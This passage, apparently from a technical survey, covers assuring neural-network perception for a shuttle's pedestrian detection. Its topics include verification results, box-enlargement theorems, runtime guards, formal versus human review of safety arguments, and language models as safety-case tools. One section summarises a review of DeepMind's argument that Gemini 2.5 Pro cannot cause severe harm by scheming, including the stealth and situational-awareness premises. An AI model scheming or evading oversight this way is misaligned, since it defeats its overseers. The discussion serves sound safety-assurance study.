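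Neural-network verification can prove a property only if someone can write it as a formula, and nobody can write "reports every pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Rueß and Burton call a difference between the intended function and the specified one a "semantic gap". They attribute such gaps to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to decisions that used to rest on human intuition. They say this difficulty comes from the task and would remain with any kind of AI.

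Researchers therefore verify properties that they can specify. In the most common kind, they take one image *x*<sub>0</sub> and allow every pixel value to change by at most *ε*. They then ask whether the network *f* keeps giving an acceptable output:

$$\forall x:\ \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \ \rightarrow\ f(x) \in \mathrm{Acceptable}$$

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 1, each value may stay the same or go up or down by one step. Even a tiny image then has far too many variants to test one by one, so the software calculates with ranges instead.

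For example, a network might take one input *x* between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two neurons. One neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that the sum is at most 2, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the input range at 0. On each side one neuron outputs exactly 0, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the property. The leading tools use tighter bounds but combine them with the same kind of splitting.

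A verifier can end with a proof, with a counterexample, or with neither when its time runs out. These are some results of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026:

| Network | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object detector (YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
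| Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The detector's 66 proofs are an achievement, but the researchers had to shrink the problem first. They replaced the main part of the original YOLO network with a much smaller one and trained it to resist small changes. The input images are 52 by 52 pixels, and a 1,920-by-1,080 frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The proved property is that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, and the published description sets no minimum for how well that box must fit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same detector and image size, so this test had not grown in a year.

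The traffic-sign results are more useful as a warning. This benchmark allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps and tested three networks, including the one that scored 96.45% on German signs. Each network had 15 properties, and the verifier found counterexamples to 36 of the 45. The other two networks account for at most 30 of those, so this network failed at least 6. A safety team would want to know that, although the contest doesn't show how often such images would occur on a road.

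A "proved" result in this contest also means less than it does in PVS or Lean, because the verifiers are large programs that can be wrong. For Ladner and colleagues, proofs that others can check are a long-term goal. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Its two developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

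### A camera that turns

Small independent changes to pixels are a poor model of how images from a camera on a moving vehicle change. When the camera turns slightly, edges move across the image and some pixels go from black to white. A region that allowed every pixel to change this much would contain mostly meaningless noise, and no network could pass verification over it.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) describe the camera's movement directly in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. For each pixel, they calculate which point of the original image would appear there after the camera turns by a given angle. This makes the pixel's value a function of the angle, and they enclose that function between straight line segments.

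To make sure that the function stays inside, they use a limit *L* on how fast it can change. Suppose that a pixel has the value 0.30 at one angle and 0.34 one degree further on, and that *L* is 0.2 per degree. The highest value it could reach in between is then:

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.34}{2} + \frac{0.2 \times 1}{2} = 0.42$$

If that is too loose, they sample the angle halfway and calculate again. An existing verifier then uses the finished bounds to check the network for every angle in the range.

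This works for any scene when the camera only turns, but if the camera also changes position, the scene has to be nearly flat, like a road sign or a runway. Pedestrians aren't flat, and moving the camera sideways reveals parts of the background that they had hidden.

The network in the team's case study decides whether a runway is visible but doesn't locate it. The team reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible, and started from images that the network had already classified correctly. They still found the network vulnerable to camera movement. According to *LARD 2.0*, other researchers have verified networks that locate the points an aircraft uses to work out its position and orientation.

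### Why this isn't a proof that the network detects pedestrians

Suppose that a future verifier could handle full-size images, and that the engineers proved the property for the regions *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>n</sub> around all *n* of their test images. To extend the result to the road, they would need one more premise:

$$\mathrm{ODD} \subseteq R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

This is false, though it has the same form as the completeness condition that showed dusk was missing. If a woman in a dark coat in front of a white wall moves sideways by a single pixel, the values along the edge of her coat might change from 30 to 220, which puts the new image far outside a region that allows changes of one step. No realistic number of test images would fill the gaps between such regions.

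The property is also defined relative to the network's output for the original image. If the box in that image cuts off a pedestrian's leg, the boxes throughout the region may cut it off too, and the proof of stability will still hold. Someone still has to check the original box against the actual pedestrian.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that locate keypoints, adds that the methods tested in these competitions treat the network in isolation. They relate its inputs to its outputs and leave out the rest of the vehicle. A proof that a box moves by no more than three pixels therefore supports no conclusion about collisions without another argument about distances and braking.

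### A theorem about enlarging boxes

It is also possible to prove something that holds for every network. Cheng and colleagues chose the enlargement factors for their post-processor by measuring predicted boxes in the training images. Schuster and colleagues calculated instead how large the factor would have to be in the worst case. If the IoU between a predicted box and its label is always at least *t*, then multiplying the predicted box's width and height by this factor, with its centre fixed, always covers the label:

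$$k = \frac{2}{t} - 1$$

A calculation in one dimension confirms the formula. Let the label run from 0 to 1 and the prediction from 0 to *t*. They overlap over a length of *t* and together cover a length of 1, so the IoU is *t*. The prediction's centre is at *t*/2, and it reaches *t*/2 to either side. To cover the label it has to reach the point 1, which is 1 − *t*/2 from the centre:

$$\frac{1 - t/2}{t/2} = \frac{2}{t} - 1$$

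For *t* = 0.5, the factor is 3. The prediction from 0 to 0.5 then expands to −0.5 to 1, which just covers the label, so no smaller factor would always be enough.

The proof for real boxes uses the overlap between the prediction and the label. The label's area is at most 1/*t* times the overlap's area, and in the worst case all the excess lies on one side, as in the one-dimensional example. Enlarging the overlap by a factor of *k* would therefore cover the label. The predicted box contains the overlap, and still does when both are enlarged by *k*, so the enlarged prediction covers the label too.

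Schuster and colleagues compared the theorem with measurements on simulated street scenes. For the widths of cars, they found:

| Lowest IoU allowed | Factor from the theorem | Largest factor measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

At an IoU of 0.5, this approach to safety makes every box three times as wide and three times as high. Each box then covers nine times the area, which causes more unnecessary braking than a smaller, measured factor would. On average, boxes needed a factor of only 1.075, with a standard deviation of 0.118.

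Adding a generous margin to the average is not enough. Six standard deviations above the average would give a factor of 1.78, but one car in the data needed 2.26. Even if the measured average and standard deviation are the true ones, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that fewer than 2.8% of boxes need a larger factor, and that limit is far too high for a pedestrian crossing.

Schuster and colleagues correctly stress that their factor, unlike a measured one, doesn't depend on whether behaviour in the training data carries over to new images. But their theorem assumes that the IoU never falls below *t*, which is still a claim about the network. To use the theorem on the road, the engineers have to show that this assumption holds throughout the ODD, where nobody draws labels, and their evidence will again be a sample of labelled images. A higher *t* makes the enlargement smaller but the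 assumption harder to satisfy. Like the original post-processor, the theorem doesn't cover pedestrians whom the network misses, a problem that Schuster and colleagues leave to future work.

The engineers gain a simpler premise. They can concentrate on one quantity that developers already measure, and no longer have to support a claim, as in E1, about every way of processing the boxes.

Conformal prediction is a statistical alternative that allows some failures. Engineers take labelled images that they didn't use for training and find the margin that the predicted boxes would have needed to cover, say, 95% of the objects. A box with this margin will then cover a new object about 95% of the time, provided that the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. The sign classifier in Belgium would not have met this condition. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal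 Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the method to runways, with margins that are either fixed or proportional to the size of the box.

### From the test bench to the planner

Test results apply to a particular set of weights running on a particular computer. A digital fingerprint of the file can show that the shuttle has the weights the team tested, but the outputs can still differ, because engineers often round a network's weights to fit a vehicle's chip or use a different routine to shrink the camera image. The most direct check is to run the whole test set on the shuttle's computer and compare the results box by box.

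Proofs about the network have a similar weakness, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every intermediate result. The organisers of the 2026 competition had to specify the software version and processor on which they checked each counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs extremely close to the limit, the verdict can still depend on these details. Bloomfield (2026) points out more generally, in *Understanding*, that even a proof that software is correct does not show that the model behind it is valid or that the tools introduced no errors.

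A change to the planner can invalidate the argument even if the network stays the same. Suppose the testers measured the miss rate by counting every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. If a programmer later sets the planner to ignore boxes below 0.6 because the shuttle brakes too often, the measured miss rate no longer applies.

Schuster and colleagues give an example in which the planner's behaviour appears in the calculation. Their planner keeps an extra 50 centimetres free on each side of every box, so the post-processor can enlarge the boxes a little less. If *X* is this buffer and *W* the greatest width at which an object can appear, the remaining factor is:

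$$k_{\text{rest}} = \max\left(k - \frac{2X}{W},\ 1\right)$$

The largest car that German law allows is 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. It can appear 7.43 metres wide, the length of its diagonal. With *k* = 3, the factor drops to 3 − 1/7.43, or about 2.87.

Suppose an update reduces the buffer to 20 centimetres so that the vehicle can pass through narrow streets. The required factor rises to about 2.95, and boxes enlarged by 2.87 may no longer be safe. Engineers can prevent this by proving that the planner keeps at least 50 centimetres and rerunning the proof after every update. The buffer is a number in conventional software, so this premise suits a theorem prover much better than any claim about pedestrians.

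### Measuring the network or guarding it

None of this evidence brings the network up to the standard of a conventional safety-critical component. Developers can respond by measuring more precisely how often the network fails, or by designing the vehicle so that its safety depends less on the network.

Dong and colleagues, a group that includes Xingyu Zhao, want to measure. They argue that proving the complete absence of failures in a region is neither necessary nor realistic, since every practical application accepts some risk. Instead of asking whether any input in a small region fools the network, they estimate what share of the inputs does. In simplified form, they divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up:

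$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_i P(\text{input in cell } i) \times P(\text{error} \mid \text{cell } i)$$

The competition would count a region with one bad image in a billion as refuted, but here that region adds almost nothing to the total. A cell with many errors matters if the system often receives inputs from it. The target might be for the whole system to be at least as safe as a human operator.

The group tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The method covers classifiers, but a pedestrian detector must also locate each person. It also needs the probability of each cell, which nobody knows well for camera images. If these probabilities come from last year's recordings, the total will be wrong once scooters appear on the road.

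In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective*, last updated in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby argue for placing less trust in the network and relying more on simpler guards and the design of the system around it. The shuttle could carry a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whenever anything larger than a football is in the shuttle's path. The engineers can specify this guard almost completely, because it doesn't have to distinguish a pedestrian, such as a wheelchair user or a child, from a mannequin.

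A lower speed also helps. At 8 kilometres per hour, the shuttle would have stopped in time for the student who stepped off the kerb 8 metres ahead, because it would need at most 6.4 metres even if the stopping distance shrank only in proportion to the speed. Brake tests provide the evidence for that.

Guards also have drawbacks. The scanner will stop the shuttle for a drifting plastic bag, and it can't predict when a person on the pavement is about to cross. For some tasks, such as reading a traffic light, a simple guard may not exist. A human can't always serve as the guard either, since Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking has to happen faster than people can react. Landing systems have an advantage because a runway's shape is known, while pedestrians vary too much in shape for a geometric check. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*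 mentions earlier work that checks whether the points a network has located fit together geometrically.

The two responses can support each other, because a guard lowers the reliability that the network has to reach:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{network misses}) \times P(\text{guard misses} \mid \text{network misses})$$

Suppose that the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, which a test of manageable size can support, and that the guard misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, together they will miss one pedestrian in 100,000. But heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If the guard misses one in five of the people whom the network misses, the combined rate is one in 5,000, which is 20 times as high. To find out which figure is right, the engineers need many recordings of pedestrians whom the network missed, and these recordings take longer to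 collect as the network improves.

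## Does mechanised checking catch more faults than human review?

Engineers have to gather all this evidence whether or not a machine checks the argument. Formalising the argument is extra work, worthwhile only if it exposes faults that reviewers would miss or take longer to find. No published experiment appears to have tested whether it does. The available evidence is a few worked examples and a small study of faults in real safety cases, which researchers have interpreted in opposite ways.

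### Forty-five faults in three safety cases

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues chose three of eight publicly available safety arguments that people could follow without expert knowledge of the field. The first supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a whole, and the third argued that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. For the two airspace cases, they examined only the main GSN diagrams, eleven pages in all.

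Two of the researchers read the cases separately and noted any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then agreed on which notes described real faults. Graydon adds up the results:

| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons (premises that don't bear on the claim) | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language, here ambiguity | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 |
| Red herring (irrelevant material that distracts the reader) | 5 |
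| Hasty generalisation from too few examples | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition (assuming that safe parts make a safe whole) | 2 |

For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that someone had specified aspects of the training.

The two reviewers found mostly different faults. One found 27 and the other 26, but only 8 were the same. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" were a single inference that the argument repeated, and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few times. If that inference counts once, there were 31 faults. One reviewer found 24 of them, the other found 12, and both found 5.

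These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found 5 of the first reviewer's 24 faults, or about 21%. If the 12 faults the second reviewer found were also 21% of the total, there would be about 58 faults, and the pair would have missed nearly half of them. The estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every fault was equally easy to find, which is unlikely. They also disagreed about what counts as a fault. In the case about vertical distance, each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap.

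### Opposite conclusions from the same study

Rushby cited this disagreement in 2013 as a sign that human review of safety arguments is not very reliable and that mechanised support could make it more precise. In a 2015 survey, Graydon used the same study to question whether formalisation would help.

Graydon searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". Some searches returned tens of thousands of results, so Graydon looked at only the first 60. Screening by title and abstract left 72 papers, and reading the full texts left 20. One person made all these decisions, so the survey may have missed some proposals, but it aimed to describe the kinds of proposal rather than count them.

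None of the twenty papers gave substantial evidence that formalising an argument is beneficial. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. Eleven proposed writing some or all of the content in symbolic, deductive logic, but only one of these tried to show that real safety cases contain the faults such logic could catch, citing Greenwell and colleagues. According to Graydon, only Rushby openly treats the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

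Graydon's main objection is that none of the seven kinds of fault in the three safety cases is strictly formal. A fault is formal if it remains visible when meaningless symbols replace all the names in the argument. For example, "if the brakes fail, the shuttle doesn't stop; it didn't stop; so the brakes failed" is wrong whatever the words mean. A prover can't detect an ambiguous word, as the Desert Bank example showed, or notice that important evidence is missing. It also can't stop an author from asserting a rule that leads to the wrong conclusion.

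Graydon accepts that human reviewers overlook faults, but the study doesn't show how often they overlook formal faults, which is the rate relevant to mechanical checking.

### What formalising might have done to these faults

Graydon is right that a prover can't judge what a premise means. Formalisation could still help, because translating an English argument into formal logic can turn an informal fault into a formal one.

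In the flight training argument, the premises are that parts of the training have been specified, and the conclusion is that its design is valid. The premises don't imply the conclusion, so an attempted proof would have failed without an added rule such as "if the training is specified, its design is valid". A person who sees that rule written out might reject it, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

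The fallacy of composition was in the case for the whole airspace, where one argument covered each geographic area in turn but ignored controllers handing aircraft over to neighbouring areas. Whether a proof would expose this depends on how the engineers state the claim. If they claimed that every *pair* of aircraft keeps a safe distance, with one sub-claim for the pairs inside each area, the completeness proof would fail, as it did for dusk, because no sub-claim covers two aircraft on opposite sides of a border. If they claimed instead that every *aircraft* follows the rules of its area, the proof would succeed, because each aircraft belongs to some area.

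Mechanised checking might also reveal red herrings, because PVS can list the premises that a proof used, and an irrelevant premise would not be on the list. It would probably miss an ambiguous word, since an author can turn the word into an equally ambiguous symbol.

In Greenwell and colleagues' terms, the missing claim about labels in the pedestrian detector argument was an omission of key evidence, perhaps caused by a misleading use of language. Neither is a formal fallacy. Yet formalising the argument exposed the omission, because Cheng and colleagues had to say which box the goal was about. Formalising an argument can therefore expose more than formal fallacies, though this doesn't contradict Graydon's view that people must still review the premises.

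### Translation or proof?

The example doesn't show that the theorem prover was necessary. Cheng and colleagues could have noticed the omission while writing the formulas, as Rushby did with the unused integrity levels. If most of the benefit comes from translating the argument into formulas, engineers could write out the important claims precisely without learning to use a prover.

Once PVS accepts the argument with the added premises, the team also knows that those premises are enough to establish the goal as written. Someone who notices that the labels matter still doesn't know whether anything else is missing. A careful reader could work out whether four premises are enough, but probably couldn't do so for hundreds that change at every release.

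Both examples are weak evidence of a benefit in practice. Cheng and colleagues wrote the flawed argument themselves and didn't compare their method with human review. Researchers are also more likely to publish an example in which formalising exposed a fault than one in which it found none.

### What people found by checking the logic by hand

People can also look for gaps between claims without using formulas. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined an argument that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The argument's claims form a tree like those in a perception case. Two of the reviewers each took a branch, questioned every element in it and then criticised each other's work.

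The review team found several faults in how the claims fitted together:

- Steps lacked a side claim to explain why the lower claims were enough.
- Terms such as "severe harm" had no precise definition.
- The top claim covered all severe harm, but the argument dealt only with harm through scheming.

A proof attempt would probably have exposed the missing side claims. If the translator had used separate symbols for "harm" and "harm through scheming", it could also have exposed the mismatch in the top claim, which resembles the one between labels and pedestrians. It would not have required a definition of "severe harm", just as PVS did not require one for "cover".

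The reviewers also objected to an either/or step. DeepMind argued that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that this model lacks at least one of them. In symbols, the argument is:

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{Harm} \rightarrow (\mathrm{Stealth} \land \mathrm{Aware}) \\ &\neg\mathrm{Stealth} \lor \neg\mathrm{Aware} \\ &\vdash \neg\mathrm{Harm}\end{aligned}$$

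This argument is valid, so a prover would accept it. The reviewers objected that a stealthy model without situational awareness could still do harm if someone supplied the necessary information in its prompt. People had to think of this objection, which challenges the premise that harm requires both abilities.

The review doesn't show how much the step-by-step check added to ordinary reading. All six team members first read the case on their own, and their combined notes already contained many of the later findings. The members with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. The whole review took about four person-months, with no separate figure for checking the logic.

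### What formalising costs

A safety case has many readers besides the people who certify the system. Graydon lists operators who change procedures, engineers who modify the design and safety staff who monitor the system in service. Software engineers have usually studied formal logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not have. If misunderstanding a formal argument leads them to make more dangerous mistakes than the prover prevents, formalisation makes the system less safe.

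Formalising also takes time. In three of the papers Graydon surveyed, engineers would write the argument informally first and then formalise it. Another group reported that some of its industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal one. A formal version may also make it harder to judge whether evidence is good enough. An assessor has to know which claims depend on the evidence, and in a GSN or CAE diagram they can find those claims by following the lines upwards.

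Human review also takes a lot of effort. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which proposes language models as reviewers, notes that manual review requires considerable expertise. Reviewers may even have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument and its evidence. A fair comparison therefore needs to include the effort and expertise each method requires.

### What practitioners use

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. All of them used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. Only 5 described checking at each step whether the premises support the conclusion, which is the kind of review most like a proof check.

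One practitioner recalled that their organisation had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When staff deliberately tried to cast doubt on the argument for the first time, they found about 25 problems they had never noticed, and about 12 were not easy to fix. This is only one recollection, but it suggests that reviewers can find many more faults by using a better method, without a theorem prover. A test that compared provers only with ordinary reading would therefore overstate the provers' advantage over human review.

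*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most two of these 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0, the method that Clarissa supports, as a way of gaining confidence. The exact number is unclear because Diemert and colleagues grouped small counts to protect anonymity. They recruited through their own professional networks and asked open questions, so someone could have used the method without mentioning it. The figure is therefore not an adoption rate, and it is even weaker evidence about the use of PVS or Lean, which Assurance 2.0 doesn't require.

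The interviews also suggest why a new method would spread slowly. Thirteen of the practitioners named extra work as a barrier to using methods for assessing confidence, and 12 named inadequate guidance. Nine worried about how to become confident in the assessment itself.

### Why there are still no numbers

Diemert and colleagues compare their interviews with five earlier studies of practitioners, published between 2008 and 2022, with 9 to 52 participants each. All five used interviews or questionnaires, so they collected opinions and didn't measure how many faults anyone found. This is partly because companies rarely publish complete safety cases, which contain trade secrets and admissions of remaining risk. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments and for reports of how much effort each method takes.

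The Toronto group's case studies with its Lean tools don't fill this gap, and newer proposals also rely on case studies. *Defeater Cards* (2026), for example, uses two to demonstrate a way of documenting defeaters. The problem extends beyond formal logic, and *Safety Cases* asks which research methods could produce evidence that safety-case methods work at all.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would review safety arguments and mark the faulty ones. The trials were meant to test whether the researchers' list of fallacies makes reviewers more accurate, so even a clear result would not have shown what a prover adds.

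### An experiment that could settle it

Graydon suggests comparing volunteers who look for both formal and informal fallacies with volunteers who look only for informal ones and leave the formal ones to a machine. This would show how much time the machine saves and how many formal fallacies people miss. But the omission in the pedestrian argument was not a formal fallacy in the original English, so this comparison could fail to measure the benefit of formalising that argument.

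A better test would start with complete safety cases for perception systems, from which the experimenters remove known sub-claims. They would then divide reviewers into four groups, matched for experience in safety engineering and logic:

| Group | What its members do |
|---|---|
| Reading | Review the case as they normally would |
| Doubting | For each step, try to imagine the premises being true and the claim false |
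| Translation | Write the claims as formulas, without a prover |
| Proof | Write the formulas and try to prove the top claim |

Everyone would have the same total time, including any time spent writing formulas. If the translation group did better than the doubting group, writing formulas would be worth the effort. If the proof group did no better than the translation group, using the prover would add nothing to a single review.

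The experimenters should plant several kinds of omission and report the results for each. A proof attempt should expose a missing link between labels and pedestrians, but it could easily miss an omission about undetected pedestrians or low sun. An average over all three kinds would depend mostly on how many of each the experimenters planted.

If a member of the proof group completes the proof by asserting that the existing premises imply the goal, the experimenters should count this as a miss. They should also include some cases with nothing removed, so that they can count false alarms.

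In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), a study of security reviews, participants who followed written guidelines found an average of 23.7 out of 48 flaws in about two and a half hours and reported only about two that weren't real. Reviewing a safety case is a different task, but if reviewers there also find about half of the omissions, another method could find many more.

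Suppose that the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. A standard calculation gives about 170 independent results per group. If each reviewer looks for 20 omissions, nine people might seem enough. But a good reviewer tends to find more of everything, so one person's results are correlated, like the frames in a video clip. With a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, 20 results are worth about:

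$$\frac{20}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 6.9$$

Each group would then need about 25 reviewers, or 100 in total. Diemert and colleagues invited 29 practitioners and interviewed 19, so the experimenters would probably have to include students or engineers from related fields. They would need fewer people if each person tried all four methods, but someone who has learned to doubt every step can't easily go back to ordinary reading.

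A second round could test the benefit that Cheng and colleagues expect for teams with frequent releases. Everyone would receive a revised version of a case they had already reviewed, with a new omission. The proof group could update the formulas and rerun its proof, while the others would have to decide which parts to read again. The prover might save time in this round even if it did not help in the first. To test whether the formal version is harder for other readers to understand, managers and mechanical engineers could answer questions about either that version or the prose, as Graydon proposes.

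Planted omissions can only include those the experimenters thought of. To learn about omissions that nobody expects, each group should also review a real safety case with nothing removed. Independent experts would then judge every reported fault without knowing which group found it.

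## Can language models translate safety arguments into logic?

Writing the formal version of an argument has been the most laborious part of checking it by machine, and language models may now reduce that work. They already write machine-checked proofs at a large scale. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the model Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and produced 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). Invented steps do little harm in this kind of work because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and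 the model has to try again (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

These results are evidence about writing proofs, not about safety arguments. The property Claude proved for the libraries was precise from the start. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property was that a program exits normally without crashing, for inputs under 64 MB and in a model of one type of processor and operating system. "The enlarged boxes safely cover the pedestrian" is far less precise. Once Cheng and colleagues had chosen their formulas, the proof took only eleven commands. The hard part of a safety argument is choosing the formulas, and a proof checker can't detect that a well-formed formula means the wrong thing.

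### From a claim to a suggested sub-claim

A complete pipeline for the pedestrian argument would have five steps:

1. An engineer writes a claim in English, such as "the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian".
2. A language model translates the claim and the claims beneath it into formulas.
3. The model writes a proof, and the theorem prover checks it.
4. If the proof fails, the prover returns an open goal. Here, the enlarged box covers the label, but it remains to show that it covers the pedestrian.
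5. The model turns the open goal into a suggested sub-claim in English, "the labels cover the pedestrians", and the engineers look for evidence.

The prover checks only step 3, so a bad translation in step 2 or a false sub-claim in step 5 gets past it.

*Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) presents an early tool that does much of this. A language model suggests how to split a goal into sub-goals and translates each goal into a constraint, and the user can correct both. A solver then checks whether the sub-goals imply the goal and returns a counterexample if they don't. In tests with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2, the generated cases were 50% to 80% similar to human-made ones. But similarity is a poor measure for finding missing claims, because a pedestrian argument with only E1, E2 and E4 has three of the complete argument's four premises and still lacks the one about the labels.

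Clarissa, the toolset that checks cases against written rules, uses language models for a narrower task. Open-source models pick out each claim's object, property and environment, which are tedious to enter by hand. Because the models only pick out phrases, they have few chances to change their meaning. In 2024, Murugesan and colleagues called this language-model support "limited".

The closest recent example of the whole pipeline concerns ordinary software. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a framework in which language models build assurance cases for libraries written in C. The models write a contract stating what each function requires and delivers, then try to prove in the theorem prover Rocq that the code fulfils it. If a proof fails, they may revise the contract.

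One example is a function that counts the items in a list. The first contract didn't limit the list's length. The proof failed at the line that adds 1 to the count, because a long enough list would exceed the largest number the counter can hold. The revised contract requires the list to be short enough to avoid this, and the proof succeeds. The failed obligation has become a new sub-claim, and whoever calls the function must now show that the list is short enough.

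Accord proved memory safety for all 259 functions in seven test cases, using about 500,000 lines of Rocq to cover 6,626 lines of C. People spent an estimated 26 hours on review, with at most 8 on any one case. They had to judge whether the contracts expressed the intended requirements, which the prover could not do.

Translation is only one of three tasks that researchers have given to language models:

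| Task | What the model produces | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating claims | Formulas and proofs | A prover checks the proofs, and people check the formulas |
| Reviewing the argument | A list of faults in the prose | People |
| Proposing defeaters | Doubts about particular claims | People, who investigate each doubt |

### Models as reviewers

*LLMs as Judges*, from November 2025, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published GSN cases, using the GSN standard's four review criteria. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt and ran each five times, which produced 960 reviews. An assessor then rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

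Detailed prompts helped considerably. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average, 1.95 (lower is better), when its prompt contained step-by-step instructions and a sample review. GPT-4o had the worst, 3.59, when its prompt contained neither. Even with the best type of prompt, the models' usefulness scores were between 3.00 and 3.55 on the criterion most like a proof check, which is whether the premises together support the conclusion.

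The models also graded the cases, and their grades hardly agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Part of the disagreement arose because DeepSeek-R1 usually graded more harshly than the others, so the models may have noticed more of the same faults than these values suggest.

For example, one reviewed case, for an infusion pump that delivers drugs to a patient, had two goals mistakenly labelled G3. The goal about giving too much of the drug had no support, but the case contained evidence for the other. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first goal was unsupported, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both were.

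The study had no complete list of the faults in these cases, so it can't show what share of them the models found. It also used models well behind those of late 2026, which would probably score better. But better models would still need the relevant documents. The reviewers flagged references to outside documents as faults because nobody had given them those documents. According to *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), generated arguments can likewise be syntactically valid but unsound when the model relies on general knowledge instead of the product's own documents. For example, a model can't tell whether the shuttle's labels are supposed to include an outstretched leg if it has never seen the annotators' instructions.

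### Models that propose doubts

A defeater can be useful even if it's incorrect, because it only has to make someone check. But a model can generate hundreds, and engineers have limited time. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, therefore tried to automate the sorting. They used 171 AI-generated defeaters from an earlier project, about a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored from 0 to 2 how well each defeater described the flaw, its location and the reason for concern.

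The experts often disagreed. For the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, they chose the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so their totals would have led to about 57% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, compares the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the chance agreement *p*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02$$

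The highest value for any part of the defeaters was 0.44. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the experts' scores. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means a perfect match with the reference scores. This shows that software can imitate expert ratings of whether a defeater is specific and reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the doubt is justified or which doubts the language model never raised.

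*Defeater Cards*, from June 2026, provides a format for recording defeaters but does not score models. It derives 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers. One criterion is to record the background and expertise of whoever raised the doubt, "human or automated". An assessor could then see whether all the doubts about a detector came from the same model.

### The NASA survey

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed this field for NASA and found 14 works. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed formalising parts of an argument. Only eight described a study of whether the proposal works.

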